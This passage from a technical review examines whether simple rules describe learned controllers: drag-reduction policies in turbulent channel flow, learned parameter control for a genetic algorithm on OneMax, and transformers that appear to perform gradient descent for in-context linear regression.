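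To find out which features mattered, Sonoda and colleagues tested simplified rules in the larger channel. One formula covers the rules below:

$$v_{\text{wall}}=\text{clip}\,(a\,u'-b\,v'),$$

where "clip" limits the action to between −1 and 1.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition control | 0 | 1 | 23% |
| Sharp switch on $v'$ | 0 | very large | 9% |
| Gentle response to $u'$ | 0.1 | 0 | 20% |
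| Steeper response to $u'$ | 1 | 0 | 32% |
| Sharp switch on both equally | very large | equal to $a$ | 34% |
| Sharp switch on $u'$ | very large | 0 | 37% |

Opposition control and the gentle response to $u'$ share no inputs, yet their scores differ by only three percentage points. The table also shows that the learned policies are not just opposition control with a higher gain, because a sharper response helps a rule based on $u'$ but harms one based on $v'$.

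In another experiment, the reward included a penalty for strong blowing and suction. With the two largest penalties, the plotted policies resembled opposition control, and Sonoda and colleagues suggest that opposition control is optimal when strong actuation is heavily penalised. The evidence for this is thin, because those two networks reduced drag by only 7% and 14% in the larger channel. They must have differed from standard opposition control in some way that affected drag, perhaps by having a lower gain. Measuring the behavioural distance between the policies and opposition control would have revealed this difference better than comparing plots by eye.

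### A similar policy from a second group

Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, ran a similar experiment in a channel with only one solid wall. Their network also took $u'$ and $v'$ at $y^+=15$ as input. In the small channel where it was trained, it reduced drag by 43%, compared with 26% for opposition control. In a larger channel, the reductions were 30% and 20%. They think the advantage may have shrunk because the small channel has room for only one slow streak, so the network never trained on interacting streaks.

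These figures are averages over six starting flows for one of the best policies. Some training runs produced no policy that reduced drag, so 43% is achievable but not typical.

In the follow-up that varied the sensing height, Guastoni and colleagues plotted the learned policies and found that they responded mostly to $u'$, using suction for slow fluid and blowing for fast fluid. Sonoda and colleagues found much the same rule with different simulation code, so the rule is less likely to be an accident of one simulator. However, both groups used the same learning algorithm and gave their networks the same two inputs.

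### The joint-distribution test

In plane Couette flow, the fluid lies between two walls that slide in opposite directions. Linot, Zeng and Graham (2023), in *Turbulence control in plane Couette flow using low-dimensional neural ODE-based models*, trained a network to control two long jets on one wall, where one jet blows as strongly as the other sucks. The network received a 25-number summary of the whole flow. Under its control, 21 of 25 turbulent test flows (84%) became laminar within 900 time units. Another group's results for opposition control in the same flow imply a success rate of 58%, even though opposition control could act everywhere on both walls.

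The network's policy has 25 inputs, too many to show on a two-axis plot, so Linot and colleagues plotted how often each combination of jet velocity and vertical fluid velocity above the jet occurred while the flow was still turbulent. If the network performed opposition control with a gain of 1, the points would lie on a line with a slope of −1.

At $y^+\approx10$, the height that earlier work found best for opposition control, the slope was positive. The jets tended to blow where the fluid was already rising, and Linot and colleagues call this anti-opposition. At $y^+=33$ the slope was negative, as in opposition control, but the points were widely scattered. Linot and colleagues conclude that the network's strategy is much more complex than opposition control.

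So the same controller opposes the flow at one height and reinforces it at another, and whether it does opposition control depends on the height chosen. Fitting the height to the network's actions would favour $y^+=33$ over $y^+=10$, but the scatter would still leave a large error. The fitted rule would also be a strange form of opposition control. This channel is about 3.8 half-heights wide, which Linot and colleagues equate with roughly 100 wall units, so $y^+=33$ is near the middle of the channel, not close to the wall.

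The positive slope at $y^+\approx10$ might reflect the jets' effect on the flow rather than the network's response to it. The network holds each action for five time units, and a blowing jet pushes up the fluid just above it. If the plot includes velocities from after the jet started, this push could account for some of the slope. Using only the velocities immediately before each decision would rule this out.

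Films of the flow suggested a different strategy. In one example, the network drew a slow streak over one jet, broke it up and then formed two narrower streaks, which died away. This two-streak pattern appeared in about half of the runs that became laminar. When Linot and colleagues started a simulation from the pattern with the jets off, the flow still became laminar. This test is more informative about how the controller succeeds than the slope at any height, because it shows that the controller only has to bring the flow to the pattern.

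### Correlated inputs

In ordinary turbulence, fast fluid tends to move downward (sweeps) and slow fluid upward (ejections), so $u'$ and $v'$ are negatively correlated. A controller that uses only $u'$ and blows wherever it is positive will mostly blow where the fluid is descending, as opposition control does.

Suppose a controller's action is exactly $0.1u'$. Let $u'$ have a typical size of 3 and $v'$ a typical size of 0.5, with a correlation of −0.4. Plotting the action against $v'$ then gives a best-fitting line with a slope of

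$$0.1\times(-0.4)\times\frac{3}{0.5}=-0.24,$$

with a lot of scatter around it. A negative slope with a broad distribution is what Linot and colleagues found at $y^+=33$, so their result doesn't establish that the network responds to the vertical velocity at that height.

In this example, fitting the action to both velocities at once would recover the correct coefficients of 0.1 and 0, because the fit includes every input the controller uses and the two velocities are not perfectly correlated. The method is less reliable for a network that reads the whole flow, since the fit may omit the input that matters. Many other measurements may also substitute for that input. In Linot and colleagues' work, the controller did about as well when a second network estimated the 25 numbers from measurements of friction along one wall. One could therefore approximate its policy well without using the velocity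 at any height.

The correlation also depends on which controller is running, so the choice of comparison states matters again. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) reports that sweeps made up 48.8% and ejections 39.1% of the distribution under opposition control. Under four learned policies, sweeps fell to between 2.3% and 11.3%, while ejections rose to around 50%. A rule that blows when $u'$ is positive and sucks when it is negative acts in the same direction as opposition control during sweeps and ejections, and in the opposite direction otherwise. If these percentages are shares of events, the two rules would agree on direction about 88% of the time in the flow under opposition control, but only about 52% to 61% of the time in the flows under the learned policies.

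One of those four learned policies also looked like opposition control at the wall, where both produced weak, small-scale blowing and suction. The other three acted in large patches stretched along the flow. But that one policy changed the balance of sweeps and ejections much as the other learned policies did, so its resemblance to opposition control depends on whether one compares the blowing and suction at the wall or the flow itself.

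Interventions on the controller's input can separate these cases:

1. For a network that reads only $u'$ and $v'$, hold $u'$ fixed and vary $v'$, then do the reverse. The plots by Sonoda and by Guastoni and their colleagues already contain this test. Moving straight up the plot changes the action under opposition control, but hardly changes it for the two networks with a vertical border.
2. For a network that reads the whole flow, change the vertical velocity at $y^+=10$ in the data it receives, keep the velocity at $y^+=33$ the same, and see whether its action changes. Then swap the two heights. The simulated flow itself should stay as it was, so that only the controller's response can differ.
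3. Repeat the test with changes to $u'$ and to the friction at the wall, since either could be what the network really uses.

The second test is difficult because the fluid is incompressible, so changing one velocity component in one place generally requires changes to others nearby. Without those changes, the edited flow is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. An alternative is to search the recorded flows for pairs that nearly match at one height and differ at the other.

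If a controller is written as readable code, researchers can also remove one step at a time. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) does this for a rule that combines both velocities. Removing the positive response to the streamwise velocity lowered the score to about 0.10–0.16, which supports the earlier evidence that $u'$ matters. Removing the step that rescales the measurements lowered it further, to 0.02–0.05, but that result is harder to interpret because the rest of the rule was written for rescaled inputs and might fail for that reason alone.

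### Controllers trained on an explanation of the flow

In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025), Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues trained a network to predict the flow a short time ahead. They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a network's output. Here the values measure how much the velocity at each grid point matters to the accuracy of the prediction. The team rewarded one controller for reducing the overall size of these values, and others for reducing friction, sweeps and ejections, or streaks.

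Each controller trained in a small channel, then ran without retraining in three other flows: a larger channel, a channel with a higher Reynolds number (which gives the turbulence a wider range of scales), and a boundary layer growing along a flat plate. The table gives the percentage drag reduction.

| Controller | Small channel | Larger channel | Higher Reynolds number | Boundary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
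| Opposition control | 28.1 | 22.9 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| Friction reward | 36.5 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 8.1 |
| Sweep and ejection reward | 36.2 | 26.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Streak reward | 34.4 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| SHAP reward | 37.4 | 33.7 | 23.5 | 32.0 |

In the small channel, where the four learned controllers were trained, their drag reductions are within three percentage points of one another. In the boundary layer, which was held out of training, one does almost nothing and another reduces drag by about a third. Opposition control beats every learned controller there except the one trained with the SHAP reward.

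A difference between the plotted policies may explain the results in the boundary layer. All four learned controllers blow hard when $u'$ is large and suck hard when it is strongly negative, but they differ when $u'$ is between −1 and 1. The friction-trained policy switches abruptly in this range, while the SHAP-trained one changes gradually. To test this explanation, one could replace one policy's response in this range with the other's and rerun the simulation.

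Beneitez and colleagues chose the best policy from several training runs for each reward. Without knowing how much results vary between seeds, we can't tell how much of the 1.8-point gap in the larger channel comes from the reward and how much from chance. The 24-point gap in the boundary layer is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also based on only one policy per reward.

The SHAP values explain the network that predicts the flow, not the controller, so a good result doesn't reveal how the controller works. Beneitez and colleagues acknowledge criticism that SHAP values can be unstable when inputs are correlated, but argue that dependencies in turbulence are mostly local, and that training on detailed data over time makes the values reflect causes. The prediction task can't justify this causal claim, because a network can predict well from a quantity that merely accompanies the cause.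 A more direct test would be to disturb the flow where the SHAP values are high and compare the effect with that of equal disturbances elsewhere.

### How the earlier figures stand

*Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) still describes opposition control as a commonly used baseline for turbulent channels. The finding that networks can beat it has held up in larger channels, where networks trained to reduce friction beat it by 4 to 12 percentage points in Sonoda and colleagues' study, 10 in Guastoni and colleagues' and 9 in Beneitez and colleagues'. The 43% in the small channel is a poor estimate for larger ones.

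In the larger channel, the friction-trained network's lead over opposition control shrinks from nine percentage points to about three once the energy used for blowing and suction is subtracted. Beneitez and colleagues calculated net savings of 25.9% for the network and 22.7% for opposition control. The friction-trained network often jumps between full blowing and full suction, which takes a lot of power. The SHAP-trained controller used about half as much power and saved 30.6%.

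## Tuning an evolutionary algorithm: a proved rule and a learned one

Sonoda and colleagues' best flow controller was a simplified rule that they wrote after inspecting their networks. Nguyen, Doerr and Le (2025) took the same step more formally for an evolutionary algorithm. In *Multi-parameter Control for the (1+(λ,λ))-GA on OneMax via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained networks on a problem with a mathematically analysed baseline, then wrote a formula based on what the networks did. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) extended this work by tuning the formula's constants. The algorithm is faster with the tuned formula than with the baseline, but the formula may no longer describe the networks.

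### OneMax and the genetic algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps the changes that help. OneMax is a standard test problem for such algorithms. The task is to maximize the score $f$, the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits. The solution is the all-ones string, but the algorithm can use only the scores of the strings it tries. Its running time is the number of strings it evaluates before it reaches the solution.

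The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm keeps one current string $x$ and repeats three steps:

1. **Mutation.** Draw a number $\ell$, make $\lambda_m$ copies of $x$, and flip $\ell$ randomly chosen bits in each. Keep the best copy, the mutant.
2. **Crossover.** Make $\lambda_c$ children by mixing $x$ with the mutant. Each bit of a child comes from the mutant with probability $c$ and from $x$ otherwise. Children identical to $x$ or to the mutant need no evaluation.
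3. **Selection.** Take the best of the mutant and the children, and replace $x$ with it if it is at least as good.

The algorithm draws $\ell$ at random, with a mean of about $\alpha\lambda_m$, and redraws it if it is zero. The crossover probability is $c=\beta/\lambda_c$. The four adjustable parameters are the population sizes $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_c$, the mutation coefficient $\alpha$ and the crossover coefficient $\beta$.

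Late in a search, nearly all bits are correct, so most flips are harmful and the mutant usually scores lower than $x$. Crossover can repair the mutant by keeping a helpful flip and undoing the harmful ones.

### The theoretical rule

The analytic baseline sets $\alpha=\beta=1$ and uses the same size for both populations:

$$\lambda_m=\lambda_c=\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-f}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $f=9{,}900$, 100 bits are still wrong and $\lambda=\sqrt{n/(n-f)}=\sqrt{100}=10$. The algorithm makes ten copies and flips about ten bits in each, or about 100 flips in all. One bit in 100 is wrong, so on average one of those flips corrects a bit. The rule takes a square root because $\lambda$ copies with $\lambda$ flips each make $\lambda^2$ flips, and $\lambda^2$ has to be about $n/(n-f)$ to correct one bit on average.

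Suppose $\ell$ is 10. At least one copy then corrects a wrong bit with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%. A mutant with one corrected bit and nine spoiled bits scores 9,892. To beat $x$, a child must take the corrected bit from the mutant and none of the spoiled ones. With $c=0.1$, each child does so with probability $0.1\times0.9^9\approx0.039$, and at least one of ten children does so about 33% of the time. Roughly one round in five therefore improves the score.

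*Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (Doerr and Doerr, 2015) proves that the expected running time under this rule grows in proportion to $n$. It also proves that the time grows faster with any fixed $\lambda$, and that no way of varying the parameters makes it grow more slowly than $n$. *Optimal Parameter Settings for the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm* (2016) extends the result for a fixed $\lambda$ to other fixed choices of the mutation rate and crossover probability.

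These proofs are about growth rates. Doubling $\lambda$ throughout would also give linear time, so the theory doesn't establish that the multiplier in front of the square root should be 1. The rule also isn't the best one for a given $n$. *Using Automated Algorithm Configuration for Parameter Control* (Chen and Doerr, 2023) used dynamic programming to compute near-optimal values of $\lambda$ for particular problem sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), which studied networks that control $\lambda$ alone, found that such a policy needs 5.75 evaluations per bit on a 300-bit problem, compared with 6.28 for the theoretical rule. Rounding the rule's $\lambda$ to the nearest power of two, which turns 10 into 8, raised the rule's figure only to 6.30.

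### What the networks chose

Nguyen and colleagues used double deep Q-networks (DDQN). A Q-network estimates the future return of each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's only input was the current score $f$. It had two hidden layers of 50 units and four outputs, one for each parameter, with seven possible values per parameter. The population sizes could be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ ranged from 0.25 to 2 in equal steps.

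The reward for each round was the improvement in score minus the number of evaluations, plus a constant that encouraged exploration. Training lasted 200,000 rounds. The researchers tested each network every 2,000 rounds, retested the five best versions and kept the fastest. They ran this process five times for each problem size and used the best result.

They then plotted the selected policies for six sizes, from 100 to 2,000 bits, against the fraction of correct bits:

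- The mutation population $\lambda_m$ was 1 for most of the search. It began to rise when about 95% of the bits were correct, and from there it was fairly close to the theoretical value.
- The coefficient $\alpha$ jumped to a high value at about the same point. For a few problem sizes it also started high and dipped before the jump.
- The crossover population $\lambda_c$ was approximately twice the theoretical value.
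- The coefficient $\beta$ showed no clear trend.

The factor of two is only a rough estimate, because neighbouring values that the network can choose from also differ by a factor of two. Nguyen and colleagues say that an earlier tuning study also suggested $\lambda_c=2\lambda_m$, but elsewhere in the same papers they list that study's ratio as 1.24.

### From the plots to a formula

The hand-written formula follows these observations, with $\beta$ held at 1:

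$$\lambda_m=\begin{cases}1 & f/n\le0.95\\ \sqrt{n/(n-f)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \alpha=\begin{cases}0.001 & f/n\le0.95\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\lambda_c=2\sqrt{n/(n-f)}.$$

During the first 95% of the search, the algorithm makes one copy and almost always flips one bit in it. Any child of two strings that differ in a single bit is identical to one of them, so crossover produces nothing new to evaluate. Each round therefore takes one evaluation, and the value of $\lambda_c$ doesn't matter until the last 5%.

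In the second stage, the 2026 paper replaced the four constants with free parameters and tuned them with SMAC3, a program that searches for good settings. SMAC3 minimised the average running time per bit on problems of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 bits.

| Constant | Hand-written | Tuned | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at which $\lambda_m$ rises | 0.95 | 0.9596 | 0.5–1 |
| Multiplier in $\lambda_c$ | 2 | 4.8923 | 1–5 |
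| Point at which $\alpha$ rises | 0.95 | 0.9590 | 0.5–1 |
| Early value of $\alpha$ | 0.001 | 0.00104 | 0.001–0.1 |

The hand-written formula generalises the theoretical rule. With a multiplier of 1 and both switches at 0.5, it gives almost exactly the same results as that rule, because a random starting string already has about half its bits right. Only the multiplier changed much during tuning. In the 10,000-bit example, the crossover population is 10 under the theoretical rule, 20 under the hand-written formula and 49 under the tuned formula.

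The next table extends the earlier calculation, again for a mutant with one corrected and nine spoiled bits.

| Children | Chance that a bit comes from the mutant | Chance that some child beats $x$ | Children evaluated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 5% | 47% | 8.0 |
| 49 | 2% | 57% | 9.1 |

Larger crossover populations require few extra evaluations because most of the extra children are copies of $x$, which the algorithm doesn't evaluate. Going from 10 children to 49 adds fewer than three evaluations but raises the chance of success by almost three quarters. With an unlimited number of children, the chance would approach 63% using ten evaluations, so a multiplier above 5 might do slightly better. The tuned value of 4.9 is close to the top of its permitted range and may partly reflect that limit.

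### Running times

The table shows evaluations per bit, averaged over 1,000 runs. The one-fifth rule lowers $\lambda$ after a successful round and raises it after a failure. Dang and Doerr used the program irace to tune a version of that rule in *Hyper-Parameter Tuning for the (1+(λ,λ)) GA* (2019). Their tuned version was the strongest earlier method.

| Bits | Theoretical rule | One-fifth rule | Tuned with irace | Network, $\lambda_m$ only | Network, four parameters |
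|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.47 | 6.74 | 5.48 | 6.02 | 4.81 |
| 1,000 | 6.59 | 6.89 | 5.59 | 6.34 | 5.40 |
| 1,500 | 6.65 | 6.93 | 5.62 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| 2,000 | 6.68 | 7.01 | 5.67 | 6.61 | 5.16 |

The formulas work for any $n$, and Nguyen and colleagues tested them on problems of up to 40,000 bits. The approximate runtime figures were 6.9 for the theoretical rule, 5.8 for irace, 5.0 for the hand-written formula and 4.7 for the tuned one. Tuning made the formula 6.8% faster. The tuning used only problems of up to 2,000 bits, so this is good evidence that the formula's performance carries over to larger problems. The results don't provide evidence about the networks, because they had trained only on problems of up to 2,000 bits.

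To see which parts of the hand-written formula matter, the researchers added them to the theoretical rule separately and together:

| Parts taken from the formula | 3,000 bits | 40,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (theoretical rule) | 6.72 | 6.88 |
| $\lambda_m$ | 6.35 | 6.60 |
| $\alpha$ | 5.91 | 6.16 |
| $\lambda_c$ | 5.89 | 6.08 |
| $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_c$ | 6.01 | 6.17 |
| $\alpha$ and $\lambda_c$ | 5.17 | 5.36 |
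| All three | 4.83 | 5.01 |

Delaying the rise in $\lambda_m$ helps least on its own, and it does slight harm when combined with only the larger $\lambda_c$. It helps when $\alpha$ is also small, because each early round then uses a single evaluation.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks that controlled only some of the parameters. Compared with the theoretical rule, controlling $\lambda_m$ alone cut the running time by only 1% to 7%. Controlling $\lambda_m$ and $\alpha$ cut it by over 18% on average, and adding $\lambda_c$ brought the reduction to over 22%. Controlling $\beta$ as well had mixed effects. They rank $\lambda_m$ as the most important parameter, but every network in the comparison controlled it, so the experiment can't show what happens without it.

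### Does the formula describe the networks?

The two-stage procedure combines two questions, whether the formula does what the network does and whether it performs well. All the figures above measure performance. Neither paper reports how often the formula and a network choose the same values. The researchers compared the two by looking at plots.

The running times suggest that even the hand-written formula differs from the networks. With the 2,000-bit network, the algorithm averages 5.16 evaluations per bit. With the formula, it averages 4.83 at 3,000 bits, and this average rises with $n$, so it is presumably no higher at 2,000. Each average comes from 1,000 runs and has a standard error of about 0.01. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the formula must act differently from the network in states that affect the running time.

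The formula's early value for $\alpha$ is 0.001, but the smallest value a network could choose was 0.25. With $\lambda_m=1$, the algorithm flips a single bit about 88% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and practically always when it is 0.001. The formula thus takes a tendency of the networks further than their available values allowed.

Nguyen and colleagues also used performance to decide how to treat the dip in $\alpha$ that some of the networks showed. They tried a formula that included the dip, but it was slower, so they left the dip out. This is sensible if the aim is a fast rule, but someone trying to describe those networks would have kept the dip.

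The second stage did not use the networks. SMAC3 tuned the multiplier using running times, so the change from 2 to 4.9 shows that larger crossover populations are faster, not that the networks used them. On a 2,000-bit problem with 1,980 correct bits, the theoretical $\lambda$ is again 10. A multiplier of 2 gives 20, for which the nearest value on the network's menu is 16, while 4.9 gives 49, for which the nearest is 64. If the network did choose 16 there, as "approximately twice" implies, the tuned formula is two menu steps away from it. A tuned formula that beats the network no longer describes it, though it may be a better rule. Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted a fast rule that mathematicians could analyse, and the formula can serve that purpose even if it does not closely match the networks.

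Measuring fidelity would be inexpensive, since a 2,000-bit problem has only 2,000 states before the solution. In their study of networks that control $\lambda$ alone, Nguyen and colleagues already count the states in which two policies choose differently. They use the count to track how a network changes during training, but it would work equally well between a network and a formula. The steps could be:

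1. Round the formula's values to the network's menu and report the agreement rate for each parameter, separately for the last 5% of the search.
2. Fit the multiplier $\omega$ to the network's choices instead of to running times. With weights $d(f)$ that add up to 1, a least-squares fit on a logarithmic scale gives

$$\log_2\hat\omega=\sum_f d(f)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_c^{\text{net}}(f)}{\sqrt{n/(n-f)}}.$$

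3. Use the fitted value to predict the choices of a network for a problem size that played no part in the fit.
4. Replace the network's $\lambda_c$ with the formula's, leave its other three parameters alone, and measure how much the running time changes.

The sum in step 2 is the average number of doublings between the network's crossover population and the theoretical value. It is 1 for a multiplier of 2 and about 2.3 for the tuned multiplier. The fit should leave out states where the formula's value exceeds 64, because no network could choose a larger population. The formula has only four constants and can't fit every possible policy, so a close match on a problem size not used in the fit would be informative.

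### A different training algorithm

The 2026 paper also trained networks with PPO, the algorithm used in the trading game. The networks converged to $\lambda_m=1$, $\lambda_c=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$ in every state, while $\beta$ varied randomly above 1. With $\lambda_c=1$, any $\beta$ of at least 1 gives the maximum crossover probability of 1, so the only child is a copy of the mutant. The variation in $\beta$ therefore has no effect, much like the choice between two equally good moves on the three by three grid.

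Distilling the PPO networks would produce a fixed rule that makes one copy, usually flips one bit and never uses crossover. That rule would look good on 100 bits, where the networks needed about 4.9 evaluations per bit, compared with 5.8 for the theoretical rule. On 2,000 bits, they needed about 8.3, compared with 6.7 for the theoretical rule and 5.2 for DDQN. The theory predicts this reversal, because no fixed setting can keep the running time linear.

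Nguyen and colleagues call the PPO result a policy collapse, and neither added exploration nor extensive tuning of PPO's settings fixed it. In the study of networks that control $\lambda$ alone, DDQN without enough exploration also got stuck at $\lambda=1$ in most states. A small population takes little computation in the current round, and networks can learn to choose one before they learn the later benefit of a larger one. The strategy a researcher finds in a network therefore depends on how training went as well as on the problem.

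The PPO and DDQN networks still make the same choice in most states. Both set $\lambda_m$ to 1 until about 95% of the bits are correct, so an agreement rate that counted all states equally would be about 95% for this parameter. But a search that always flips one bit spends about 70% of its time on the last 5% of the bits in a 2,000-bit problem. If states were weighted by the time such a search spends in them, the agreement rate would fall to about 30%.

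DDQN runs may differ too. The four-parameter network for 1,000 bits needed 5.40 evaluations per bit, while a network that controlled every parameter except $\beta$ needed 4.87. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the worse result to unstable learning and the larger number of possible actions, but they read the factor of two from plots that include the four-parameter network. Fitting the multiplier to all five training runs at each size would show how much of that factor comes from the problem rather than the choice of run.

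## Linear regression inside a transformer: is it gradient descent?

Nguyen and colleagues compared their formula with their networks by looking at plots. Researchers studying small transformers have gone further and, in the simplest case, compared a trained network with a textbook algorithm weight by weight.

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so any learning must happen in its internal activity. To study this under controlled conditions, several groups train small transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, where the hidden coefficients $w$ differ from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with an $x$ whose $y$ the transformer has to predict. The transformer outputs a prediction instead of an action,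 but the questions about behaviour and mechanism are the same as for a policy.

The best-known candidate is gradient descent. It starts with an estimate $\hat w=0$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

$$L(\hat w)=\frac12\sum_i(\hat w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \hat w\leftarrow\hat w+\eta\sum_i(y_i-\hat w\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. The first step from zero gives $\hat w=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$.

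### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer treats each example as a token, here the vector $(x_i,y_i)$. An attention layer computes a key and a value from every example and a query from the token it is updating. It multiplies each value by the dot product of that example's key with the query, then adds the sum of the results to the token. Standard attention first passes the dot products through softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, while linear attention uses them directly.

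von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights for which one linear attention layer performs exactly one gradient step. The key and the query are both $x$, the value is $-y$, and a final matrix multiplies everything by the step size. The test token starts as $(x_{\text{test}},0)$. Its second entry becomes $-\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{test}})$, which is the one-step prediction with the sign reversed.

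In a small example, the inputs are $x=(1,2)$ and the targets are $y=(2,4)$, so the true coefficient is 2. The step size is 0.1 and the test input is 3. The dot products of the test input with the two example inputs are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the values −2 and −4 gives −6 and −24, and a tenth of the sum is −3. With the sign reversed, the prediction is 3, so the coefficient is 1.0. Gradient descent gives the same coefficient, $0.1\times(2+8)=1.0$.

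The layer also updates the examples. Their $y$ values fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the residuals after the first gradient step. A second identical layer therefore takes another step and raises the coefficient to 1.5.

### What training finds in a single layer

The construction shows that a layer can do gradient descent. To test whether training produces a layer that does this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten examples of ten inputs each, then compared it with the constructed layer on 10,000 new prompts. They chose the step size that gave the constructed layer the lowest error.

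Von Oswald and colleagues measured the difference between the two layers' predictions. They also compared the direction of the layers' *sensitivities* and the distance between them. A layer's sensitivity is the derivative of its prediction with respect to the test input. A prediction is a single number, which many sets of coefficients could produce, but the sensitivity has ten components. For a linear predictor, these are the implied weights, the coefficients that the layer behaves as if it had estimated from the prompt. After training, the two layers were almost identical on every measure.

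They acknowledged that the algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the layers' weights. After one rescaling, which doesn't affect the output, the trained weight matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same error as either. Since the layer performs only this one attention operation, layers with matching weights use the same mechanism.

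This is unusually strong evidence, but for a very small network. Mahankali and colleagues have since proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better on such tasks than one gradient step. Successful training therefore had to produce that solution, so the result is little help in predicting what a network would learn if several strategies worked equally well.

The match also held outside the training range of −1 to 1. When von Oswald and colleagues used larger inputs, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together. In the small example, doubling the inputs to $(2,4)$ makes the outputs $(4,8)$, and a step of 0.1 then gives a coefficient of 4.0, twice the true value. A layer that solved the regression exactly would still give 2.

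In another test, they multiplied the hidden coefficients instead of the inputs. This is less informative because, for given inputs, gradient descent and all the rival methods below give predictions proportional to the $y$ values. Doubling the coefficients doubles every method's prediction, so the test could show that the network uses none of these methods, but it couldn't distinguish between them.

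### Deeper networks and GD++

Plain gradient descent no longer matched the trained networks when they had more layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one network that applied the same layer twice and another with five different layers. Both made smaller errors than gradient descent did with two and five steps, respectively. They resembled gradient descent early in training but became less like it as they improved.

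The repaired version, GD++, also changes the inputs at every layer:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is an extra parameter. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives back plain gradient descent, so GD++ is a parameterised generalisation of it. One attention head can change the inputs and take the gradient step at the same time.

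The change helps because examples usually vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda$ be the spread of the examples in one direction, meaning the sum of their squared components along it (an eigenvalue of $XX^{\top}$). A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the spreads are 4 and 1, a step size above 0.5 makes the error grow in the wide direction, while one below 0.5 removes less than half of the error in the narrow direction. GD++ turns each spread into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=1/8$, the spreads of 4 and 1 become 1 and 0.77, and a single step of size 1.1 removes more than 80% of the error in both directions.

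In the network that repeats one layer, GD++ needed only one step size and one $\gamma$. GD++ reproduced the network's error and sensitivities almost perfectly, including on inputs of unfamiliar scale. For the five-layer network, each layer needed its own step size and $\gamma$, for a total of ten parameters. The fit was again almost perfect on ordinary prompts, but it got worse far from the training range.

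### Mechanism or added freedom?

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed, and its extra parameters can only improve the fit. For the repeated layer, though, two other results support it. The values of $\gamma$ read directly from the trained weights were 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, close to, though slightly below, the values that their analysis predicts would best even out the spreads. Averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights also left the error unchanged. If GD++ fitted only because it was flexible, there would be no reason to expect either result.

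The evidence that the five-layer network implements GD++ is weaker. Averaging its weights with those of GD++ increased the error, at least with the simple rescaling that had worked before. The mechanism may be different, or the rescaling may just have been too crude for several layers. The scale test is also less convincing, because von Oswald and colleagues limited the token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer in both the network and GD++. This caps both errors, so at extreme scales the two curves would level off even if the methods were different.

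The five-layer network also made almost no error on ordinary prompts, so it would agree closely with any other near-perfect solver on them. Ten parameters are few for a network with a couple of thousand weights, but von Oswald and colleagues did not fit an equally flexible ten-parameter alternative, such as gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) and separate settings for each layer.

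Their networks were simpler than real transformers in other ways. With softmax, a single attention head did worse than one gradient step, although two heads together came much closer. When $x$ and $y$ were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer apparently copied each $y$ next to its $x$, which left only the second layer to do the regression.

### Ridge regression and least squares

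Least squares goes straight to the coefficients with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\rho$ for large coefficients:

$$\hat w=(S+\rho I)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad S=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

Least squares is the case $\rho=0$. With noisy examples, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the Bayes-optimal prediction.

The next table compares these methods on the small example, with a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 5.

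| Examples | One gradient step | Ridge | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=(1,2)$, $y=(2,4)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $x=(1,1)$, $y=(2,2)$ | 0.40 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| $x=(2,4)$, $y=(4,8)$ | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

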